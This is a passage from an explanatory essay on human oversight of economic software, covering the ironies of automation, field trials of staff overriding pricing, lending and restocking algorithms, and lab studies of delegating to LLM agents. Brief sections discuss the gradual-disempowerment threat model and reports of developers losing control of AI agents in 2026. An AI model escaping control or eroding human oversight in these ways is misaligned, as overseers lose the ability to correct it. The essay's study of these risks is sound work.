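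The losses in their worked cases are small. With three candidates and a standard kind of random error, total welfare falls by about 4%. In a case with three firms, each firm's hire is worth 0.551 on average with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. One of their models allows arbitrarily large losses, but only because it ignores how much better one candidate is than another, and they advise caution about it. In other versions, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or helps. The problem also disappears if the algorithm is good enough, since a perfect shared ranking would give the two firms the two best candidates. Sharing is therefore mainly a concern when software is somewhat better than people, and the problem should fade as models improve.

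Later work mostly suggests that the loss is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose in this way and concludes that the risk does not seem grave, though it leaves open whether this holds in other models of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest when firms can choose whether to adopt the shared technology. It also finds that a shared "ensemble", which averages the estimates of separate models, did best, with the separate models close behind and one ordinary shared model further back.

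In the milk example, if 100 shops pool their independent forecasts, each with a typical error of 10 cartons, the pooled forecast has a typical error of 1 carton. Every shop then shares that smaller error. The harm in the hiring example came from discarding independent information, which an ensemble keeps. However, competing firms may not want to share their forecasts, and a fault in the averaging software would still affect them all at once.

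### People who have to take over

Firms often rely on a person to notice when software is failing and take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this works less well than it sounds. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Automation leaves the operator with two jobs, monitoring the system and taking control when it fails. Taking control requires skills that fade without practice. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target, as the milk program did with its old stock count. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have lost this skill. He then has to wait for feedback on each action, and he can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from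 his attempt to fix it. He also takes over only when something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

The operator also needs up-to-date knowledge. Bainbridge notes that operators who control a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. A shop owner who last set prices three years ago has more to catch up on. She no longer knows how customers react when coffee goes up by 10p, or which supplier has been late recently. She will now get fewer overrides right, but the share she must get right to break even hasn't changed.

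Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. She concludes that automatic alarms must do the monitoring, although someone then has to notice when an alarm fails.

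Good automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Suppose a pricing program is set to keep a shop's weekly sales steady, and a better shop opens nearby. The program cuts prices slightly each week, so sales look normal for months. By the time the owner checks her profits, she may have little money left to respond with. A limit on how far prices can drift would trigger an alarm that a sales target alone would not.

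Bainbridge pointed out that managers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow each one at the computer's speed, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Human review can therefore add little safety for the effort it takes. In one study she cites, computer assistance made the whole system perform worse because operators still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer's as well.

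Her remedies include regular periods of manual control, practice on simulators and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. She argues that only an automatic response can handle failures that develop within seconds, and that nobody should build the plant if a reliable response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats her point that supervisors need skill to know what to look for.

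How far this applies to economic decisions depends on how easily a firm can stop. A shop can switch off its ordering program and repeat last month's orders for a week. A trading firm with large open positions is closer to an aircraft in flight, because it can lose money by stopping as well as by continuing.

### Whether people can still correct the economy

Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend a similar worry to the whole economy, arguing that people could gradually and permanently lose influence over it without any AI system seizing power.

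They argue that the economy now serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Firms pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have money to spend. This dependence is what lets people influence firms through strikes, boycotts and ordinary shopping. If AI replaces most human labour, wages stop being the main way money reaches people, and what people want has less effect on what firms produce.

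Competition drives the process in their account. A firm that keeps strict human oversight loses business to a faster one that lets AI decide. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, so human ability declines before automation arrives. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay wealthy but direct a shrinking share of the economy. They also describe a severe one in which people struggle to afford land, energy and other basic resources.

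Competition pushes firms to drop oversight only when it costs them more than it saves them. If reviewing a program's decisions costs a firm $200 and prevents $250 of its own losses, a rival that stops reviewing will do worse. The danger is clearest when others bear part of the loss. If the same review prevents $150 of losses to the firm and $100 to everyone else, the firm saves $50 by dropping it, but society as a whole loses $50. Liability rules that make the firm pay the other $100 would give it a reason to keep the review.

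*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could become concentrated among a few business executives, officials and owners of capital once states no longer need their citizens' labour. But it finds little argument that those people would lose power too, as long as AI systems do what their developers intend. The economist Roger Myerson, in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also warns that AI's productivity could concentrate global power and undermine political institutions. The claim that power will become concentrated among a few people seems better supported than the claim that everyone will lose it. For someone who lives on wages and owns little, though, it may not matter much whether a few people control the economy or nobody does.

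*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A different objection is that the change will be slow enough for people to manage. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which mainly responds to predictions of superintelligence. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms must turn new methods into products, people must learn to use them and organisations must change how they work. In their view, people and organisations would stay in control, and controlling AI would make up a growing part of human work.

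In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguished between having access to AI and using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT users got access to "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that many limits on AI's power, such as regulation, lie outside the systems, so better technology would not remove them.

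Only 2% of British financial firms granted agents broad autonomy in 2026, which fits their view so far. But *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a transformation can be gradual and still be unlike any earlier one. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual process, and they worry about where it leads. A slow pace helps if people use the time to notice and correct problems, which becomes harder if they keep losing economic influence.

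Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their position. In their 2025 guide, they acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI became able to improve itself. After AI developers lost control of some agents in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, but maintained that warning signs had appeared well before serious harm. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace, but also called for serious reform of institutions.

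## Field experiments inside firms

In a field experiment, a firm assigns some of its ordinary decisions at random to a program and the rest to people, or lets staff overrule the program in only some decisions, chosen at random. It then compares the results. With enough decisions, both groups contain about the same share of hard ones. Comparing the decisions staff chose to overrule with the ones they left alone wouldn't show whether overruling helps. Managers overrule the program when something looks unusual, so those decisions may have been harder from the start.

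The trials below come mainly from retailers and lenders, which make thousands of similar decisions and record how each one turned out.

### Car loans

The most direct comparison between people and software comes from car lending. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied 140,000 loan applications that were randomly assigned to human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms, or to an automated system. The automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. If 100 of every 1,000 loans from the human underwriters had defaulted, about 93 of every 1,000 from the automated system would have.

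The machine's loans also carried higher interest rates, so some of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more. But higher rates usually make loans harder to repay, so the lower default rate suggests that the system also assessed risk better. The profit figure is less certain than the default figure because some loans were still running when the data ended, and Jansen and colleagues had to estimate what they would eventually earn.

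Human underwriters did about as well as the program on simple, low-risk loans, but fell behind as the loans became riskier and more complex. The gap was also wider at cut-offs where Jansen and colleagues saw a high potential for agency conflict, meaning that someone involved in the loan had interests different from the lender's. If a borrower with a credit score of 600 gets a better deal than one with 599, anyone who earns a commission on the loan has a reason to get a 599 raised to 600, and a human underwriter may go along with it. A program earns no commission, though people can still give it false information.

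### Merchants at car-parts chains

Most firms that automate a decision still let staff overrule the program. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured how this discretion affected profit at a car-parts retailer. A software tool flagged products for removal from particular stores, but merchants, the employees who choose what the chain stocks, could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

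The merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77% on average, but raised it for products in their growth stage and lowered it for mature and declining ones. The split by stage is the firmer result, because the gain on growing products was clear in all of the study's robustness checks, while the average loss was only marginally significant in several. A tool that relies on past sales has little data when a product is new, whereas a merchant may know that a popular car is about to reach the age when a certain part wears out.

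A trial published five years later found the opposite average effect. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports on a car-parts chain whose merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock levels. Letting them do so earned 4.92% more profit than full automation.

The division of labour may explain the difference. In the later trial, the merchants supplied what they knew about demand and let the algorithm weigh the costs, while in the earlier one they overruled the algorithm's conclusion. This is a guess, because the trials also covered different sets of products.

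The later trial also shows how hard it is to improve a forecast. If a program's forecast has an error ε and a merchant changes the forecast by η, then:

variance of the new error = variance of ε + variance of η + 2 × covariance of ε and η

The merchant's changes add noise, measured by the variance of η. They reduce the total variance only if they offset the program's errors by enough to outweigh that noise. Suppose the program is always wrong by 10 cartons, too high or too low with equal chance, and a merchant always changes its forecast by 10. A change in the right direction removes the error, and a change in the wrong direction doubles it to 20. She has to be right 75% of the time to leave the average squared error unchanged. With changes of 5 cartons, she needs to be right only 62.5% of the time.

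The merchants in the trial met this standard. According to Kesavan and colleagues, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of 1,768. The merchants cut the average squared error by about 60% for growing products but hardly changed it for established ones. Only 521 of the 17,476 products in the trial were growing.

Merchants' changes were more profitable for products from large suppliers, even though the gain in forecast accuracy for those products was too small to distinguish from chance. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by the gross margin each had earned the year before and found that the top tenth accounted for about two thirds of the benefit from human judgement and the top fifth for 97%. In three of the lower tenths, merchants' changes reduced profit. Merchants had changed about 80% of the forecasts for established products, including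 those with low margins. They could have skipped most of those changes and made the chain slightly more money.

### Discounts at Zalando

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two trials at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, covering around 700,000 products in total (*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, 2024). Each week an algorithm chooses a discount between 0% and 70% for every product in every country, to maximise profit at a given revenue target. Category managers, who each specialise in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it, but only to lower a price, and they set the same discount in every country.

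Pricing managers at Zalando then approve these overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check the overall level of discounts in their country, so they never look at most of the individual prices.

The pilot lasted 15 days and covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, Zalando used its own forecasts to compare the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price, and included only the half of overrides that ranked lowest. It blocked these overrides for randomly chosen groups of similar products and didn't tell the category managers.

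The larger trial lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treated groups, good or bad. Across the whole range this had no significant effect on revenue or profit, which is unsurprising, since managers had overridden only about 7% of the prices. The effects on the products with overrides were much larger:

| Effect of blocking overrides | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
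|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: lower-ranked half of overrides | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Larger trial: all overrides | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Larger trial: lower-ranked half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +10.5% (not significant) |
| Larger trial: higher-ranked half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The pilot's 237% increase in profit is probably so large because these products earned very little to begin with. Some of the groups in the pilot were making a loss on average, and a rise from €1 to €3.37 is also 237%. In the larger trial, blocking the same kind of override, the lower-ranked half, raised profit by only 10.5%, with a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way. The trials were also short for fashion. A coat that doesn't sell at the higher price in two weeks has to sell later, perhaps at a deeper discount.

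The case for overrides rests more on the higher-ranked half, where blocking the managers' discounts cost Zalando about a third of the profit on the products concerned, so the managers had known something useful. Huelden and colleagues point to fashion trends that are hard to put into data, and to the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum weekly price change. These limits stop the algorithm from acting on an uncertain forecast, but a manager who is confident about a product can exceed them.

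Under one proposal, Zalando would use the forecast to screen overrides, accepting the promising ones and blocking the rest. This would reverse the arrangement Bainbridge criticized, in which firms ask operators to check computers that decide better than they do.

### Why managers override good advice

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, tested a pricing tool for its clearance sales in two countries in 2008, and clearance revenue rose by 5.8%. It then introduced the tool everywhere but left the final decision to each country's manager. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that in the winter sales of 2010, managers followed 61% of the tool's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% in franchise countries.

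Managers gave the tool's recommendations some weight, but overrode them far more often than Zara had expected. Typically, the tool recommended keeping a price unchanged and the manager cut it anyway. The median recommendation was no markdown, while the median decision was a markdown of about 20%.

The managers' pay doesn't explain this, because Zara paid them in proportion to revenue, which the tool maximised. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute this to an old habit. Before the tool arrived, managers divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sales, and cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale. That rule clears the stock but doesn't necessarily maximise revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 jumpers and would sell 80 at €20 or all 100 at €15. The higher price brings in €1,600 rather than €1,500, but leaves 20 jumpers visibly unsold.

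Zara later gave managers feedback on their own pricing decisions, using the revenue measure that the tool was maximising, but this had no significant effect. When it also added a reference point, so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad, franchise managers followed the tool 9.5 percentage points more often. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who deviated more earned less revenue. The deviations were not randomly assigned, so part of this link may exist because managers with harder markets intervened more.

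Managers can also pick the wrong moments to trust software. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* reports a field experiment in which store managers received automatic recommendations about when and how much to order. The managers often delayed orders that the system recommended, rushed to place others that it hadn't, and ordered more than it suggested. In what the researchers call the compliance trap, managers complied least when demand was steady and easy to forecast, which was when the algorithm was most accurate, and tended to follow it when demand was erratic and their own judgement could have helped most.

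Laboratory work by Balakrishnan and co-authors, summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in Management Science, could explain this pattern. People tend to settle on a fixed compromise between their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they have information the algorithm doesn't use. Suppose a program suggests ordering 50 cartons of milk. A shopkeeper who knows the road will close tomorrow thinks 20 would be right, but she splits the difference and orders 35, which is too many. The next week the program suggests 50 again, and she orders 60 because she has a vague feeling that 70 would be better, when she should have kept to 50. Telling people which inputs the algorithm uses reduced the problem, because they could then see whether their own information was new.

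### Rationing overrides

Theory suggests that a manager should often limit an agent's choices instead of approving each one. A Chinese operator of smart vending machines tried limiting how workers could override its restocking algorithm. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 553 workers into three groups. The first couldn't override the algorithm, the second could override it freely, and the third could only reduce the quantity of at most two products per machine.

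Compared with no overrides, free overrides lowered inventory by 1.95% but also lowered sales by 1.19%. Under the two-product limit, inventory fell by 1.28% with no drop in sales. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to workers using their two overrides on products where they had better reason to disagree. The benefits were largest for experienced workers, for products on which workers had stronger incentives and, as at the car-parts chains, for products in their growth stage.

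A limit of this kind is simpler than Zalando's screen because it doesn't require predicting which overrides will be good. It also cuts the time that workers spend reviewing the program. It works badly on days when the program is wrong about everything, such as the first day of a factory closure, when a worker may need to change every product in the machine. A firm could let workers ask for an exception on those days.

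### A salesperson's own habits as advice

An American metals retailer that sells mostly aluminium to local manufacturers provided an unusually clean test of whether a formula can set better prices than a person just by being more consistent. It has no price list, so its salespeople set a price for every request.

In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a separate formula for each of the firm's 17 salespeople to predict the profit margin that person would normally charge. The formulas used the cost, the weight, the metal market, the client's history and similar facts, but not what the client had just said on the phone. Across the whole sales team, such a formula explained about two thirds of the variation in margins.

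For eight working days, about 60% of new quotes, chosen at random, triggered an email showing the salesperson the price that her own formula recommended. The other quotes triggered a similar email without that price, so the extra moment of reflection couldn't account for any difference. The trial covered 2,075 quotes with 4,142 items. Profit per item was $10.95 (11%) higher when the salesperson saw the recommendation.

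An 11% gain is large for a formula that only tells salespeople what they usually do. They moved their price towards the recommendation in only about 19% of cases. If the whole gain came from those quotes, it was roughly $56 per item, over half the average profit on an item. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer also ran a simulation in which the formulas set every price, and estimated a gain of only 4.9%. Salespeople may have followed the advice just where it helped most, but the experiment lasted only eight days, so the true effect could well be smaller than 11%.

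In the simulations, using another program to send routine quotes to the formula and complicated ones to the salesperson raised expected profit by 7.8%. The salespeople's prices earned more than their formulas' prices on unusual orders, such as those with many items or metal that needed cutting.

### Which decisions people improve

Human underwriters did worst on complicated loans, but salespeople in the aluminium trial did best on complicated quotes. The likely reason is that the software had the relevant facts in the loan trial but not always in the aluminium trial. A difficult loan application mostly contains more numbers to combine, and the program can read them in the file. With a difficult metal order, the client may mention that a machine has broken down and the part has to arrive tomorrow. The salesperson can charge more for that, but her formula has no input for it.

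Difficulty alone is therefore a poor reason to give a case to a person. The person needs to have relevant information that the program lacks. Growing products are the best-supported example, since people did better on them in both car-parts trials and in the vending trial. These products have short sales histories, so a program that learns from sales has little data on them, and a person's knowledge of the market counts for more. A person's overrides on these products are also the most likely to be right more often than they must be to break even.

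People can also add value by noticing inconsistencies in an algorithm's output, which are specific evidence of a mistake. In a field experiment on loan evaluation by Wang and co-authors, also summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue*, evaluators working with an algorithm did better than either alone in all four versions of the task. The gains were considerably larger when evaluators overrode the algorithm because its output was inconsistent.

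This result doesn't contradict the one for car loans, because Jansen and colleagues compared people with a machine, while Wang and co-authors tested people who could see a machine's answer and correct it.

### Overrides change what the program learns

Many pricing programs learn from the sales that follow an override, so overriding a price today also affects the prices they recommend next month. Maxime Cohen and three co-authors analyse this effect, and Cohen's consultancy summarises their work in CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026).

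Suppose a program has always charged £3 for a sandwich. It has data on how many people buy at £3 but none on how many would buy at £3.40. A manager who overrides it and charges £3.40 for a week provides that data, even if profit falls that week. But if she charges £3.40 only when there is a festival in town, the data will show higher prices and higher sales together. Unless the program also has data on the festival, it may estimate that the higher price doesn't reduce sales, and then charge too much on ordinary days long after she has stopped overriding it.

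Cohen and co-authors find that people and an algorithm together can beat either alone, but only if the people's judgement differs enough from the algorithm's to improve what it learns and is not so biased that it makes the algorithm worse. Early overrides are valuable mostly because they improve what the algorithm learns. Once it has learned most of what it can, overrides are worth making mainly to correct its errors. Firms therefore have a reason to allow more overrides in a program's first months than the immediate profits would justify.

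*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) describes a pricing system for holiday lets that learns while the owner can override its recommendations. In each situation x, she accepts the recommended price with probability p(x) and otherwise sets her own. If p is always 1, she has delegated the decision completely, and if it is always 0, the system has no influence. In between, the system has to learn from a mixture of its own prices and hers, and it must record which price guests saw. If it recommends £120 but the owner charges £90 and a guest books, crediting the booking to £120 would make the system overestimate demand at that price.

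The rental system uses a large language model for only a small part of the decision. It sets the price by multiplying three numbers: the going rate among competitors, a multiplier from the language model and an adjustment for demand on the day. The language model's multiplier reflects the property's reviews and location, and the system updates it monthly. With a going rate of £100, a multiplier of 1.1 and a daily adjustment of 0.9, the price is £99. A mistake by the language model would shift the price by some percentage for a month, but an owner could notice the error and correct it.

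### Does adding a person usually help?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of the evidence, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were more promising for creating content and for tasks where people outperformed AI alone.

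The result depends on a strict benchmark, which compares the combination with the better of the person and the program working alone. Suppose a person judges 70% of cases correctly, a program 85%, and the person with the program's help 80%. The program improves her judgement a great deal, but the firm would do better to use the program alone. If the firm doesn't yet know which of the two is better, the combination may be a sensible choice, at least until the firm has run a trial.

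The experiments also come from many fields besides business, and they predate most current models. Better models could change the results in either direction. Such models make fewer mistakes for people to catch, but their explanations may also be good enough to help people see which mistakes are worth catching.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) discusses the meta-analysis and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to whether people learn while they work with AI. People who never find out which of their overrides were right have no way to improve them. The paper also notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements works well. Problems arise when people see the AI's answer and have to decide how to use it. A firm might therefore gain more by asking its merchants for a forecast before they see the program's, and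 then averaging the two.

The field trials fit the average from Vaccaro and colleagues better than they first seem to. Unrestricted overrides reduced profitability in the earlier car-parts trial and sales from the vending machines, and made no clear difference to profit at Zalando. People did better where the firm restricted their role by letting them change only the forecast, limiting the number of overrides or giving them only the unusual quotes.

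### Customers, competitors and unusual years

All these trials measured success by the firm's results. When Zalando blocked overrides in its pilot, it made more money, but its customers faced prices about 30% higher and bought 65% fewer of the products. They may well have preferred the managers' lower prices. Borrowers whose car loans the machine approved paid higher interest, though fewer of them defaulted.

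One experiment did look at the customer's side. Yang and co-authors, whose work the *Introduction to the Special Issue* also covers, tested whether keeping a human adviser involved in AI-based financial advice helped clients. The adviser didn't improve the advice, but clients trusted it more and followed it more often, particularly for riskier investments, and they ended up better off. A human adviser can therefore be worth the cost without improving the advice, provided that the advice is good.

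A trial inside one firm also does not change how competitors operate. A borrower rejected by one lender's AI system can still apply to a lender with human underwriters. If every lender used the same system, she might be rejected everywhere, but an experiment at a single lender would not show this. Similarly, a metals retailer that charges more consistently might lose some clients to cheaper rivals, which limits how much it can raise prices. That limit weakens if rivals adopt similar software.

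The trials were also short. The aluminium experiment lasted eight working days and the Zalando experiments about two weeks each. In *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, a pharmacy chain gave its store managers authority over prices, and they began to use it only after two months. A two-week trial would have shown no effect. If people lose skill when they stop making decisions, that loss would take even longer to appear in the results.

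Short trials in stable firms also include few of the unusual days on which a program does worst, so they can overstate its value. Lenders seem to have a similar worry. *When Models Fail* finds that use of automated underwriting varies greatly, both between lenders and within them. This variation would be hard to explain if automated underwriting were 10% more profitable for every kind of loan in every kind of year.

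The programs that beat people in these trials also did narrow tasks. They chose a discount, a stock level or the terms of a loan, and most couldn't do anything else. An LLM agent that finds suppliers, negotiates with them and pays their invoices has many more ways to go wrong than a program that can only choose a number between 0% and 70%.

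## Laboratory experiments: people who delegate to agents

In laboratory experiments, participants usually decide for themselves which choices go to software, whereas in the field trials the firm decided. Researchers give participants a goal, pay them according to how well they meet it, and offer them an agent that can act for them. The researchers can then see who uses the agent and how it affects the people on the other side of the deal. A comparison group plays the same game without software.

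These experiments are less realistic than the field trials. Participants typically earn $10 to $20, receive a full set of rules and have never played the game before. A shop owner has years of practice and much more to lose, and she has no full set of rules for her market. Software does well when the rules are clear, and the participants are held back by inexperience, so the laboratory probably makes software look somewhat better than it would in a real trade.

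### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew only her own value for each colour. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one was picked at random to make the trade.

Good trades in this game can look lopsided. Suppose one player values red chips at 20 cents and green ones at 60, while a second player values them at 30 and 50. If the first player offers one red for one green, she gains 40 cents but the second loses 20, so the second declines. If she offers seven red for three green, she still gains 40 cents and the second gains 60. People tend to propose small, even swaps because these seem fair. In an earlier experiment with 72 people and no software, groups achieved only 53.7% of the possible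 gains.

Each player played three games, each with a different assistant running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move, and the player couldn't veto it. On every turn, players could choose to play without the assistant.

Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 62% of the possible gains, 8.4 percentage points more than the human-only groups. The coach added 2.6 points and the adviser 0.6. Even the delegate's result is only suggestive, because a gap this large would appear about 3% of the time if the delegate made no difference, or 10% of the time after correcting for the three assistants tested. The human-only groups also came from the earlier experiment, although the rules, pay and recruitment were the same.

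Zhu and colleagues think the adviser helped so little because players edited or ignored its larger trades. Players asked it for help with 55% of their offers and sent 71% of its suggestions unchanged, so roughly 39% of offers in those games were the model's own, compared with 49% in the delegate games. That is a small difference to explain such a large gap in results, which chance may have widened.

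About half of the delegate's advantage went to people who hadn't used it to make offers, although they were only about a third of the players. Compared with players in the human-only groups, these non-users gained an extra 3.9% of the possible total each, and users gained an extra 2.2%. Non-users may have gained more because the delegates proposed larger trades that left more for the other player. They may also have been better traders to begin with, since players chose whether to use the delegate. The accepted offers support the first explanation, because only delegates' offers clearly gave the receiver more than people's own offers did.

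The delegate may have helped both users and non-users in these groups, but because non-users earned more, comparing the two would make it look harmful. A trial that gives an agent to only some traders in a market can mislead in the same way.

### Skill at instructing an agent

Trading chips creates value, so one player's agent can help another player, whereas haggling over a used car mostly moves money between buyer and seller. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked each participant to write instructions for two AI agents, one to buy a 2020 Toyota Camry and one to sell it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a sale at any price in between split a $4,000 gain between them. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

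A participant's bonus was the average of her two agents' gains, divided by 1,000. If one agent bought at $19,500 and the other sold at $20,500, each gained $2,500 and her bonus was $2.50. She could run practice negotiations as often as she liked before her agents met those of other participants. In a parallel task, people haggled with each other in real time over the same car.

All the participants had the same goal and the same facts, but their agents' results varied at least as much as when people haggled directly. If the instructions had made no difference, only the randomness in a language model's answers would have caused variation. The text of the instructions explained 63% of the variation, and participants' characteristics, which the agents never saw, explained about 17%.

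These percentages are shares of variance, and the corresponding reductions in prediction error are smaller. Knowing a participant's characteristics would reduce the typical error in predicting her result by about 9%, and knowing her instructions would reduce it by about 39%. The figure for instructions may also be too high, because it comes from embeddings (long lists of numbers that summarise a text), which can match some of the variation by chance.

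Imas and colleagues call the ability to make an agent pursue one's goal "machine fluency". It differs from skill at haggling, because gender and personality sometimes had opposite effects on agents' deals and on deals between people. Better models made little difference to the results. If that continues, people who write poor instructions will keep losing money to people who write good ones, and an agent that negotiates with fifty suppliers will repeat the same weakness in every negotiation.

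*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition between negotiating agents that gives some idea of what good instructions contain. Participants refined their prompts in practice negotiations over a used lamp. According to MIT Sloan, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, and warmth helped even though the other side was a machine.

Some people would do better to give the agent examples of their past choices than to write instructions. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, about half of the participants conveyed their preferences better through past choices, a quarter did better with written instructions, and the rest did equally well with either. Past choices helped most for people who often broke the standard rules of rational choice under risk, perhaps because their preferences are hard to put into words.

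### A collusive pricing algorithm in human hands

Two shops that sell the same product earn the most in total if both keep their prices high, but either can gain for a while by undercutting the other. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people in this position can use an algorithm that has learned to keep prices high.

Their 300 participants played in pairs. In each round, each chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller if its price was no higher than 4. Sellers had no costs. If both charged 4, each earned 120. If one charged 3 and the other 4, the cheaper seller earned 180 and the other earned nothing. After every round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing. Participants played five games, changing partners between games.

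The algorithm had learned its strategy by Q-learning in simulated markets, and the strategy stayed fixed during the experiment. It charged a price of 4 in the first round and after any round in which both sellers had charged 4 or both had charged 1. Otherwise it charged 1. Participants practised against it and saw figures on how well it had done in an earlier experiment.

| What participants could do | Average share using the algorithm | Average price, first game | Average price, fifth game |
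|---|---|---|---|
| Set prices themselves | – | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Hand over pricing for a whole game | 53% | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Take recommendations and override them | 82% | 2.09 | 2.22 |

The price here is the lower of the two sellers' prices. Handing over pricing to the algorithm raised prices at first, but people without the algorithm gradually learned to keep prices high. By the fifth game, prices were lower in both groups that had access to the algorithm than in the group without it. An experiment with only one game would have found the opposite.

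One reason is that only about half of the participants let the algorithm set their prices. Two copies of the algorithm always charged 4 when they met, but they met in only about a quarter of the markets after the first game. In about half of the markets, the algorithm faced a person.

Many of those people repeatedly undercut the algorithm. They charged 3 against its 4, earned 180, and then charged 1 in the next round so that it would return to 4. This cycle earns them an average of 105 a round, less than the 120 they could have earned by always charging 4, but it leaves the adopter with only 15. This happened in 44 of the 127 markets where an adopter faced a person. Normann and colleagues argue that these participants understood the algorithm and were willing to earn less to beat their opponent. The adopters they exploited earned 21 a round, while adopters in the other mixed markets earned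 90. Adoption fell from game to game.

In the group that received recommendations, the problem was that participants overrode them. When the algorithm recommended a price of 1, participants charged more in 32% to 43% of cases. A seller who charges 3 at that point may mean it as an offer to cooperate, but the algorithm keeps recommending 1 because the two prices haven't matched. Low-price phases that should have lasted about one round lasted nearly two on average, and about three when only one seller used the algorithm. Even when both sellers used it, each earned 69 a round instead of 120.

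These participants had no information about customers that the algorithm lacked, so they didn't have the usual justification for overriding it. The algorithm's strategy also worked only if both sellers followed it through the low-price phase, so one seller's override could make it fail for both.

Customers gained what the sellers lost. Algorithms that price against each other without people can keep prices high, but here human involvement undermined the collusion. The effect may be weaker in real markets, because a manager whose pay depends on profit has less reason than a student in a laboratory to give up income just to beat a rival, and a firm may keep the same pricing software for years instead of reconsidering it after each game.

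### Delegates that pay into a shared fund

Researchers have also tested delegation in the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group risks losing its money if its members pay too little into a shared fund. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which six players start with 40 units each and pay in 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it. Each player keeps 20 if all six pay 2 every round, but only 4 on average if nobody pays.

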